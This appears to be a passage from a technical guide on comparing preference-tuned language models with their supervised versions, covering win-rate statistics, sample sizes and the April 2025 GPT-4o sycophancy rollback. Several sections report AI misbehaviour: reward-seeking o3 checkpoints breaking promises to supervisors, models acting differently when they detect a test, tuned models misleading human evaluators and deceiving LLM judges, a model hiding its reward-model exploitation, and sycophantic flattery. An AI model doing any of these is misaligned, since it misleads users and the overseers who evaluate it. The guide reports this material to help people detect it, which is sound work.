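If the judge favours length, the team can estimate what the win rate would have been if the answers had been equally long. The best-known version comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that compares a model's answers with a reference model's answers to 805 prompts, *SP^2DPO* (2026) explains. It fits a logistic regression to the verdicts, which *Reference-Grounded Data Curation* writes as

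$$P(\text{win})=\sigma\big(\alpha\tanh(\Delta\ell)+\beta d+\gamma\big)$$

where σ converts log odds into a probability, Δℓ is the standardised difference in length, and $d$ here is the difficulty of the prompt. Setting Δℓ to zero and averaging over the prompts gives the length-controlled win rate. If extra length adds 0.3 to the log odds in a typical pair, for example, a raw win rate of 60% falls to about 53%.

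The correction can change which model looks best. Shinoda and colleagues reported both rates on AlpacaEval 2 for the versions of Gemma-2-9b-it described earlier. One reward model also had a version that subtracted a penalty for every character:

| Labels from | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 40.2% | 48.4% | 1,507 |
| GRM | 57.2% | 58.8% | 1,779 |
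| GRM with length penalty | 50.0% | 61.5% | 1,400 |
| FsfairX | 58.6% | 55.3% | 1,931 |
| INF | 61.5% | 59.0% | 1,919 |

The model tuned with the length penalty has the lowest raw win rate of the four tuned models but the highest length-controlled win rate. Tuning with FsfairX raised the raw win rate by 18 points but the length-controlled rate by only 7. All these win rates are against GPT-4 Turbo, which was also the judge, so they don't measure how often a tuned model beats the original Gemma.

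A gain in win rate sometimes becomes a loss after controlling for response length. *Enhancing Small LLM Alignment through Margin-Based Objective Modifications under Resource Constraints* (2025) compared several preference-tuning methods on AlpacaEval. Most raised the starting model's raw win rate, but many lowered its length-controlled win rate. The best method reached about 36% raw and about 17% with length control.

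Length control can also overcorrect. It treats all the benefit of extra length as bias, but some longer answers win because they contain something useful. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025), a model tuned on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one tuned on labels from a simple rule based on model size. The paper suggests that the length correction probably explains the first model's low score, but people would have to read the answers to tell whether the extra text was useful.

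The estimate also becomes unreliable when the two models' answers rarely have similar lengths, because the regression then has to extrapolate to pairs of equal length. Stiennon and colleagues had this problem with news articles, where their model's summaries were about half as long as those of models trained on news. They asked labellers to rate each summary from 1 to 7, then plotted the ratings against length to compare the models over the range where their summary lengths overlapped.

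Average length alone won't show whether a model has learned a length bias. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) found that SimPO, a preference-tuning method that normalises for length, made answers shorter overall but still produced strongly length-biased models.

### Metrics that stop working after tuning

A metric that works on the supervised model's outputs may fail on the tuned model's. In the 2020 summarisation study, ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell from about 57% on the supervised model's summaries to about 50% on the tuned model's. A team that had checked ROUGE only before tuning would have kept using it without knowing it had become useless. The probability the supervised model assigns to a summary failed in the same way, with agreement falling to 50% or below.

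Metrics based on imitation, such as how well a model predicts human-written answers, can also be unfair to the tuned model, because supervised training directly increases the probability of those answers. A tuned model could do worse on this measure and still write answers that people prefer. The team should check whether each metric agrees with people's choices on pairs of supervised answers, pairs of tuned answers, and pairs with one of each.

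### Reward-seeking and tests that look like training

A tuned model might also do well on a test because it has learned to work out what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI call this *reward-seeking* in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). To measure it, they changed a model's beliefs about its grader. They trained one copy of the model on invented documents implying that the grader rewards a behaviour and that the user or developer wants the opposite, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. If the model follows the grader, the two copies should behave differently, and the size of the difference measures how strongly it does so.

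They applied this to checkpoints from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model has promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool but can't finish a coding task without it. These are the shares of cases in which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
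|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The tendency to side with the grader also rose on average across 14 coding evaluations of harmless choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the conflict in the documents was between two other authorities, such as users and developers, the gap changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a second honesty test, which involved falsifying logs, the gap was also small early in training and large later.

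A reward-seeking model may behave differently for ordinary users than in a test that resembles its training reward, where it expects a grader to reward a particular behaviour. The late checkpoint could look very honest in a test that seemed to reward honesty and then break most of its promises elsewhere. However, the study compared early and late stages of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't measure how a supervised model would differ from its tuned version. As a side effect, both sets of documents also reduced promise-breaking in the early checkpoint well below its original rate, possibly because they made honesty more salient.

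*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but did not reproduce the effect. This doesn't overturn the o3 finding, because it was one person's course project and a different model and training run could easily give a different result. It is still a reason not to assume that every model tuned this way becomes a reward-seeker. A test that resembles the reward is less worrying for a model that does not follow its grader, but the test can still share the reward's biases.

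Olmo's behaviour may nevertheless depend on whether it recognises a test. The post *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model mentioned that it was being evaluated on five safety benchmarks. The rate rose substantially after supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply after DPO and rose again with verifiable rewards. The post cites earlier work finding that such awareness inflates safety scores. If so, a safety test could overstate the safety of both the supervised model and the model tuned with verifiable rewards, compared with the DPO model trained between them.

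An experiment at Anthropic suggests a way to check for this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, and it learned to cheat on graded tasks. It still refused ordinary harmful requests, but the researchers could get it to comply by adding a visible grader and telling the model it would be graded.

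A team can run the same tasks with and without signs that they are being graded, then compare how much each model's score changes. Suppose the supervised model succeeds 80% of the time with those signs and 78% without, while the tuned model succeeds 90% of the time with them and 74% without. The tuned model is then better only when the task looks like a test. Højmark and colleagues found that models sometimes recognise even tests designed to catch reward-seeking, so the team should also include unmodified requests from real users.

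### How many comparisons a team needs

If the two models are equally good, each should win about half of the untied pairs. The number of untied pairs needed to detect a true win rate of $p$ is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.842)^2}{4\,(p-0.5)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.842 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). For a true win rate of 55%, this gives 785 pairs. Halving the difference quadruples the number:

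| True win rate | Untied pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 196 |
| 55% | 785 |
| 53% | 2,180 |
| 52% | 4,906 |
| 51% | 19,622 |

If a fifth of pairs end in ties, the team needs about 980 pairs to get 785 untied ones. A judge that randomly picks the wrong answer in 20% of pairs, regardless of which model wrote it, turns a true win rate of 55% into an observed 53%, which raises the requirement from 785 untied pairs to about 2,180. The same formula can be used to test a metric. A team would need about 400 labelled pairs to distinguish ROUGE's 57% agreement with labellers from guessing.

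With fewer pairs, the result is often too uncertain to decide which model to deploy. If the tuned model wins 55 of 100 untied pairs, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 45% to 65%, so the tuned model could be slightly worse or much better. With 785 pairs and the same win rate, the interval is about 51.5% to 58.5%. If the true win rate is 55%, a test with 100 pairs would detect the difference only about 17% of the time. The tuned model would need about 60 wins to reach significance, so any significant result would exaggerate its advantage. Showing that the tuned model is at least as good requires a non-inferiority test, not just the lack of a significant difference.

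These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Five pairs from the same prompt provide less information than five pairs from different prompts. If verdicts on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3, then 785 pairs from 157 prompts provide about as much information as 357 independent pairs. Using more prompts with one pair each is usually better. If the team uses several pairs per prompt, it should calculate intervals by resampling whole prompts.

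Comparing the models separately on many prompt groups makes it more likely that a team will miss a real difference or find a false one. If a team divides 785 pairs evenly among ten groups, each group's interval extends about 11 points either side of its win rate, so a real fall to 45% in one group could easily go unnoticed. And if the models are equally good in every group, there is a 40% chance that at least one group will show a significant difference at the 5% level.

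The team could use a stricter threshold of 0.5% for each of the ten groups, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm to about 5%. Detecting a 55% win rate in each group would then take about 1,330 untied pairs per group, or 13,300 in total. Few teams will want to judge that many, so the team could instead choose a few important groups in advance and run the full test only on those. For the others, it can treat an unusually low win rate as a warning and collect new prompts from that group to check whether the rate is still low.

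### How a narrow benchmark gain can hide regressions

Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid many of the problems with judges, but they cover only part of what users need. Matrenok and colleagues tuned a supervised Llama 8B model on LeetCode programming problems, using the share of test cases passed as the reward. The average pass rate rose from 20.9% to 30.2% with DPO and 32.7% with their own method. More supervised training on correct solutions gave 18.8%, so the gains did not come from further training on programming problems alone. But a higher pass rate doesn't show whether the model still explains code clearly or answers other questions as well as before.

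A small loss on other tasks can outweigh a large gain on the benchmark. If programming makes up 5% of expected use, a 10-point gain in quality there adds 0.5 points to the overall average, while a 2-point loss on everything else subtracts 1.9.

A benchmark that counts only correct answers can also hide an increase in wrong ones. Suppose the supervised model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and responds "I don't know" to the other 20. The tuned model answers all of them and gets 66 right and 34 wrong. Accuracy rises by 6 points, but users receive 14 more wrong answers. The team should report correct answers, wrong answers and "I don't know" responses separately. It should also test abilities that the reward did not target, such as following formatting instructions and expressing appropriate uncertainty.

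## Reading outputs, and settling disagreements with the metrics

A metric covers only the defects somebody thought to measure. People who read a model's outputs can notice others, but they also miss some, and a tuned model's wrong answers may be more convincing than the supervised model's. How the team picks and presents outputs therefore affects how far it can trust the readers' judgments.

### Two problems that were visible in the text

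*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a training run meant to teach a model to continue book passages in a positive tone. A code change reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the model kept writing fluent text. The researchers had told labellers to give very low ratings to sexually explicit continuations, so the model quickly learned to write only those, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

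Anyone who read a few outputs during the run would have seen the problem. The reward curve might not have shown it, because a reversed reward also rises as the model learns to earn it. The paper suggests letting any labeller stop a training run, just as Toyota's Andon cord lets any worker stop the production line.

In the same paper's summarisation experiments, labellers preferred one tuned model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. When the researchers read the summaries, they found that the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. Taking the first three sentences of the source did slightly better than the model, winning 55% of comparisons for Reddit and 60% for news. The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and repetition but not copying. The researchers also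 suspected that some labellers mainly checked for copying because it let them work quickly.

The researchers also found an advantage of the copying model when they checked summaries of 30 texts from each dataset. Its summaries were accurate for 26 Reddit posts and 29 news articles, compared with 8 and 19 for the supervised model. However, the copying model had been tuned from the raw pre-trained model. A version tuned from the supervised model copied much less, and its summaries were accurate for 11 and 20 texts, hardly better than before tuning.

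### Which outputs to read

A random sample of prompts from expected use shows how common a defect is. But it may contain few or no examples of a rare defect, so the team should also pick some outputs where defects are more likely.

The highest-reward outputs are worth reading because further tuning would make answers like them more common, and anything the reward overrates will probably show up in them early. The team should also read the answers that changed most, which it can find using the log probability ratio between the tuned and supervised models, the quantity that the KL divergence averages. A large value means the supervised model would hardly ever have written that answer. Long answers tend to get larger values because they contain more tokens, so the team should also rank answers by the value per token.

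These extra samples help find defects but exaggerate how common the defects are. Readers can see all the samples mixed together, as long as the team counts the extra ones separately afterwards. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which studied models tuned by reinforcement learning, took a similar approach in its human audit, which covered 552 outputs from seven sampling groups instead of only the most extreme cases.

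Some defects occur mostly in a few topics. Anthropic, as quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison, found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of Claude conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. The team should sample such topics separately, as with small prompt groups in the win-rate comparison.

### How many outputs to read

If a defect occurs in a fraction $p$ of outputs, the chance that a random sample of $n$ contains none is $(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the team needs

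$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

| Defect rate | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Reading 300 outputs gives a team about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a defect that occurs 1% of the time. If readers find no defect in 300 outputs, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Reading 20 outputs at each checkpoint would be enough to catch something like the reversed reward, but it would miss a defect that occurs in 5% of outputs about 36% of the time.

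The calculation assumes that readers recognise the defect whenever they see it. If they notice it only half the time, the team needs to read about 600 outputs to find a defect that occurs in 1% of them. Reading 300 pairs at two minutes each takes ten hours, which most teams can manage, but they usually can't read the thousands of pairs needed to find a 0.1% defect. Writing prompts likely to provoke rare, serious failures is a better way to find them.

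Finding a defect once doesn't show that tuning caused it, because the supervised model might have it too. To distinguish a 3% rate in the tuned model from a 1% rate in the supervised model with 80% power, the team would need about 770 outputs from each. The team can use the first 300 to find possible defects, then measure the most worrying ones with a separate test.

### Comparing the two models without labels

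Readers, like the judges in the win-rate comparison, should see both models' answers side by side and unlabelled. Seeing them together gives readers a fixed point of comparison. In an earlier version of the 2019 experiment, labellers rated each output from 1 to 10, but their ratings drifted during training as they got used to the changing outputs. A reader who sees only tuned answers could get used to flattery or padding in the same way.

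Removing the models' names may not hide which is which, since tuning often makes answers longer or adds formatting. After readers have judged the answers, the team can ask them to guess which ones came from the tuned model. If they guess right much more than half the time, their opinion of the model may have influenced their judgements.

Readers should write their notes before they see the reward, the win rate or anyone else's opinion, because a reader who knows that an answer has a very high reward may look for reasons to like it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* recommends describing specific problems instead of giving ratings, because two people who disagree about which problem matters most may still agree that both exist. In one of its checks, two researchers each chose the best of four summaries of a Reddit post and agreed only 61% of the time, compared with 25% for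 random choices.

The team can then sort the notes into categories and count them. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* sorted wrong answers by whether the model admitted failure, ended without admitting it, or presented the answer as successful. As a check, the researchers applied the same categories to 4,010 correct answers and mislabelled only 62 (1.5%) as admissions of failure. If the team uses language models to help count, it should not treat agreement between them as evidence that people would agree. The paper gives a similar warning about its own kappa of 0.822, which measures agreement between two model readers.

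### Reading long conversations

Some problems become obvious only over many replies. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of giving in each time a user repeats a false claim. A test of single replies would show a 5% failure rate. If the user repeats the claim 20 times and the chance stays the same at every turn, the model would give in at least once in 64% of conversations.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a *New York Times* investigation, that OpenAI acknowledged ChatGPT's safety guardrails could degrade in long conversations. They also interviewed Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose lab compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. She considered GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems but said it could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation.

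Comparing two models in long conversations is harder than comparing single replies, because the user's next message depends on what the model has just written. A team can take a real conversation and have both models write the next reply after 1, 10 and 30 exchanges. Both models respond to the same history, but an earlier model wrote the replies in it, so the test can miss a problem that builds up from a model's own replies. The team can also have people hold a full conversation with each model from the same starting instructions. This is closer to real use, but the conversations diverge and take much longer to read. A team could use the first method for most of its review and add perhaps 20 full conversations per model on the topics that worry it most.

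If the product stores information about its users, some of the conversations should include that information. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a developer trusting good metrics over the doubts of people who had used the model is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's account of 2 May 2025, the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it individually.

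Before launch, the update generally did well on offline tests of areas such as maths, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then tried it on a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. Experts also spent time talking to the model, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing, and some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its launch process didn't include a test for sycophancy.

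OpenAI therefore had to decide whether good quantitative results outweighed a vague objection from some of its testers. It launched the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, then began restoring an earlier version of the model on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

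In what it calls an early assessment, OpenAI says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from a few days earlier, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. None of these accounts describes retraining the model without the new user-rating signal, so they don't show how much of the problem it caused.

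Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that, according to their sources, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found that the new version validated users with over-the-top language, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, says testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results. But if the newspaper's sources are right, some people inside OpenAI had identified the defect before launch.

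OpenAI restored an earlier release from late March, not a supervised model. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this release was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included the restored one, had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. A comparison between two tuned releases doesn't show how either compares with the supervised model.

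Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, says the decision was hard partly because OpenAI had, by his estimate, hundreds of signals to check before a release, and researchers are used to trusting measurements over a feeling. Models often seem strange, and it can be difficult to work out what is wrong with them. He also suggests the update may have been a better assistant for most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. In that case, the A/B results could have been accurate about most conversations and still a poor basis for the decision.

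OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and improve offline tests and A/B experiments. It would also sometimes let volunteers try models before launch, and explain known limitations when it announced updates.

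### When readers are fooled

Human readers can also misjudge a model when the metrics are right. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether tuning makes wrong answers harder for people to recognise. They compared supervised models with PPO-tuned versions on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program.

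For the reading questions, the researchers tried two reward models. One imitated people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other learned from general preferences on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. For programming, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

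Thirty-five people with experience of reading and question-answering judged the answers to the reading questions, with three minutes for each and the passage in front of them. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each, and could write and run their own tests. Both groups judged both models' answers to a sample of 250 questions, without knowing which model had written each answer. No evaluator saw the same question twice, and evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

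| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong judgements, before tuning | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Wrong judgements, after tuning | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before tuning | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers approved, after tuning | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

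People approved of the tuned models more often, but correctness barely improved, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong about 58.5% of the tuned model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. They were no less careful with the tuned models. They used the full three minutes for both models' arguments and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs.

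On the reading questions, the supervised model often contradicted itself when arguing for a wrong answer, for example by defending one option at first and the other by the end. The tuned model's arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more believable. In one case it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason to agree.

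The tuned programs had fewer helper functions and more complex control flow, so evaluators found them harder to read and relied more on tests. In one example, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the dataset's tests, while the supervised model's program passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests.

In the ICLR Blogposts article mentioned earlier, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute what caused these results. They found that the code for the reading task cut the stories so short during training that about 86% to 88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story, so it could only reward arguments that sounded plausible. When they gave both models the full story, the tuned model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

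They had also switched to a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. To isolate the effect of the missing text, they kept those changes and shortened the stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original result depended on more than the missing text. They tested only the general reward and did not repeat the human study. For programming, they found that the experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense code, but they did not rerun the experiment. They report that the original researchers defended the limited information as realistic, because human evaluators also lack time and context.

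The criticism considerably weakens the claim that ordinary tuning produces misleading models, but it weakens the evidence about readers much less. Whatever made the tuned models write as they did, experienced people who had the passage or a working test environment approved many more of their wrong answers. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who spot-check a few examples could be fooled in the same way.

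*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives further evidence that a model can become less honest as its approval ratings rise. After reward-based tuning, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, which the paper describes as a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, vague wording and misleading but technically true statements. The ratings measured satisfaction, so they don't show whether evaluators believed false statements. A team that relied only on these ratings would have missed the increase in misleading language.

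When an answer can be right or wrong, readers need the source text, enough time to check it and, for code, a full set of tests. They should judge correctness separately from persuasiveness. If there isn't time to check every answer properly, checking 50 thoroughly is better than skimming 300, although 50 is too few to find rare errors.

The team should also look for patterns across many outputs. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious because their tuned models chose the same letter, A or B, for about 98% of questions. The original supervised model had a similar problem and answered B 88.5% of the time. A simple count reveals this pattern, which someone reading one argument at a time could easily miss.

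Reading the training data can also help. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that researchers had trained to exploit reward-model biases and hide that it was doing so. The three teams with access to the training data discovered the hidden objective. For an ordinary tuned model, reading a few hundred preference pairs may show where a suspicious behavior came from, or suggest one to look for.

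### What to do when readers and metrics disagree

Readers and metrics can both be wrong, so the team shouldn't have a fixed rule that one always wins. It should first check whether they are measuring the same thing. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) studied judges that look for errors in answers based on source documents. An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated a planted false claim, and the judge sometimes flagged an answer labeled as avoiding it. People reviewed 25 of these apparent false alarms and confirmed none. In 22 cases the judge had found a different error, in 2 the label was wrong, and 1 was unclear. With only 25 cases, the true rate of genuine false alarms could still be as high as about 12%, but most of these disagreements arose because the label covered only the planted claim, while the judge looked for other errors too.

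The team should then describe the suspected defect specifically enough that someone who wasn't involved could decide whether a new answer has it. "It feels off" is too vague to test, so the readers should go back to the conversations that bothered them and write down what the model did. Each suspected defect needs its own description.

The team then runs a blind test for that defect. Someone writes new prompts where it is likely to appear, both models answer them, and people who don't know which model wrote each answer mark whether the defect is present. The team decides how many prompts to use and what result would count as a problem before seeing any answers. The original readers can help write the description of the defect but shouldn't be the only judges, since they already expect to find it.

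The team also needs to check whether the metric responds to the defect. It can repeat on the metric the edit test it ran on the reward, adding the defect to about 200 good answers. If the scores hardly change, the metric's good result has no bearing on the readers' concern. If the scores rise, the metric rewards the defect, and a good result may be a reason for concern. If they clearly fall, the metric can detect the defect, and a good result is evidence that the readers are mistaken or that the defect is rare.

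The team holds the release while it does this. If the product already has a working model, a few days' delay usually does much less harm than exposing every user to a fault. A time limit, such as a week, prevents a vague objection from blocking the release indefinitely. If the blind test finds no difference, the readers can compare a new set of unlabelled answers. If they still consistently prefer the old model's answers, the test probably used the wrong description, and they should try to write a better one. If they no longer have a preference, their objection may have come from knowing which model was new.

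The same steps apply when readers like a model that scores badly. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, the suspected defect would be wrong answers that sound right. Evaluators with unlimited time and the full passage, or a complete set of program tests, could determine whether the answers are wrong. Approval from people working under a time limit would not be evidence against the lower score, because a more persuasive wrong answer also raises approval.

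For GPT-4o, the description could have been "agrees with or praises the user more than the facts justify". The test prompts would have included weak business ideas, angry messages about a friend and plans for impulsive decisions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea and was told it "has potential". If the previous release flattered users on 20% of such prompts and the update on 40%, testing both models on about 80 prompts would have given an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A few people could mark those answers in a day.

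OpenAI's existing metrics gave little reason to dismiss the testers' concern. The offline tests did not measure sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. Flattery could have raised the A/B test scores, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Lambert reports that John Schulman, who co-wrote the PPO and overoptimisation papers discussed earlier, has suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and labels the answer. Users who rate their own conversations do both, so judges who had not written the prompts would have made a better test.

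This procedure is easier to apply with hindsight. If OpenAI's testers had described the problem only as a change in tone, the first blind test might have measured tone and missed the sycophancy. The comparison model matters too. A test against the March release could have shown that the update was more sycophantic, but the March release was already too sycophantic.

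## Options between the supervised and the fully tuned model

A team that finds faults in its tuned model often has better options than releasing it or going back to the supervised model. A checkpoint saved earlier in the run may be better, and the team can make other candidates by tuning less strongly, combining the two models or correcting the reward. Each candidate needs the same tests as the first two models.

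### An earlier checkpoint

If quality rose and then fell during tuning, a checkpoint from the middle of the run may beat both the supervised model and the final one. Saving checkpoints takes little storage. A copy of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so 20 copies take about 320 GB. A team that kept only the final weights has to repeat the run to get an intermediate checkpoint.

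The best checkpoint depends on what the team measures. Lambert's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* notes that the developers of Olmo 3 released a checkpoint with higher scores in maths, coding and reasoning, although other checkpoints did better on chat benchmarks scored by language models.

An automated judge can choose badly even if it took no part in training. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, and used their scores as the reward for tuning three chat models. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the reward kept rising but the larger model's scores eventually fell, so an earlier checkpoint would have been better. When the small judges reasoned first, the larger model's scores rose very high, but the researchers read the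 outputs and found that the tuned models had learned to write answers that deceive language-model judges. GPT-4.1, which had no role in the training, preferred one tuned 8-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. The team should therefore have people read answers from the leading checkpoints before picking one.

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score also exaggerates how good it is. Suppose a team tests 10 equally good checkpoints, each on a different set of 400 pairs. By chance alone, the highest scorer's measured win rate would be about 4 points above its true win rate. The team should choose the checkpoint on one set of prompts and compare it with the supervised model on another.

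An earlier checkpoint doesn't help if quality fell from the start, as it appears to have done in Sahoo and Shenk's legal experiment. It may also be a poor compromise if the model learned a useful skill and a bad habit at the same time.

### A stronger KL penalty

Raising β increases the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. In Gans's three-answer example, quadrupling β would lower the ideal tuned model's λ from 120.9, the break-even point, to about 30 and raise its mean quality from 0.743 to about 0.86. Each new value of β needs another tuning run, and the developer has to keep a copy of the supervised model in memory to calculate the penalty.

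A KL penalty is worth using only if it achieves something that an earlier checkpoint doesn't. In the 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted like early stopping. It raised the training reward reached at a given KL divergence but did not improve the gold score, so they left it out of their other experiments.

Later results disagree. Laidlaw and colleagues found that a well-chosen penalty made a large difference, but they compared it with the end of an unpenalised run, so an earlier checkpoint from that run might have done as well. Liu and colleagues tried penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 and saw little change in how much their models exploited the reward. These weights may have been too small, since the ideal formula allows very large changes to the model even at β = 0.1.

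*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports a much larger effect from its own form of KL penalty. The penalty cut the rate at which models exploited a flaw in the reward from between 41.8% and 54.7% to at most 0.7%, except under a prompt labelled "Pro-hack", where the rate was 7.6% at the smallest penalty weight. Raising the weight further mainly reduced accuracy. This is good evidence that some penalties can stop some exploits, but it does not show that the standard penalty would have stopped this one.

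A KL penalty discourages all movement away from the supervised model equally, including movement towards answers that the reward model scores correctly. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared several strengths of this penalty with a method that keeps the model to answers like those in the reward model's training data. With the KL penalty, quality rose consistently only while the model stayed close to the supervised one. The other method avoided overoptimisation even when the model moved further away.

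In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. This steers the model away from places where a small change in its weights would change the reward sharply. They argue that exploits tend to occur in such places, for example when a judge accepts a wrong answer only because of its formatting. Their method gave higher win rates than a KL penalty, as judged by GPT, and stopped a model from fooling a language-model judge in maths. It needs an extra gradient calculation at each step, and their theory does not cover rewards that are wrong over a wide, flat region, which could include a general preference for longer answers.

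Another proposal, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026), tightens the constraint only when outputs get worse. It reports stable training and substantially higher rewards, but higher rewards may not mean better answers if the reward is biased.

The KL penalty was still the most popular way to limit overoptimisation in 2026, according to Lambert, although some large training runs now omit it. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage a bad reward can do without changing the reward. A team that already has closely spaced checkpoints should test those before training again with a stronger penalty.

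### Best-of-n on the supervised model

The team can also leave the supervised model unchanged, sample *n* answers to each prompt, and use the reward to choose one. This is easy to reverse, since setting *n* to 1 restores the original model. But with *n* = 8, the team pays to generate and score eight answers to every prompt, and the user has to wait until all eight are complete because the reward cannot rank unfinished answers.

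A small *n* often gives most of the benefit. Gao and colleagues model the reward gain from best-of-n as $R=d\,(a-b\,d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the supervised model. With invented coefficients $a=0.4$ and $b=0.1$, the gain peaks at $d=a/(2b)=2$, a divergence of 4 nats. Solving $\log n-(n-1)/n=4$ gives about 147 samples. The gain falls back to zero at $d=4$, or 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples.

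| Samples per prompt | KL divergence (nats) | Share of peak gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.6 | 64% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 90% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 99% |
| 147 | 4.0 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 95% |
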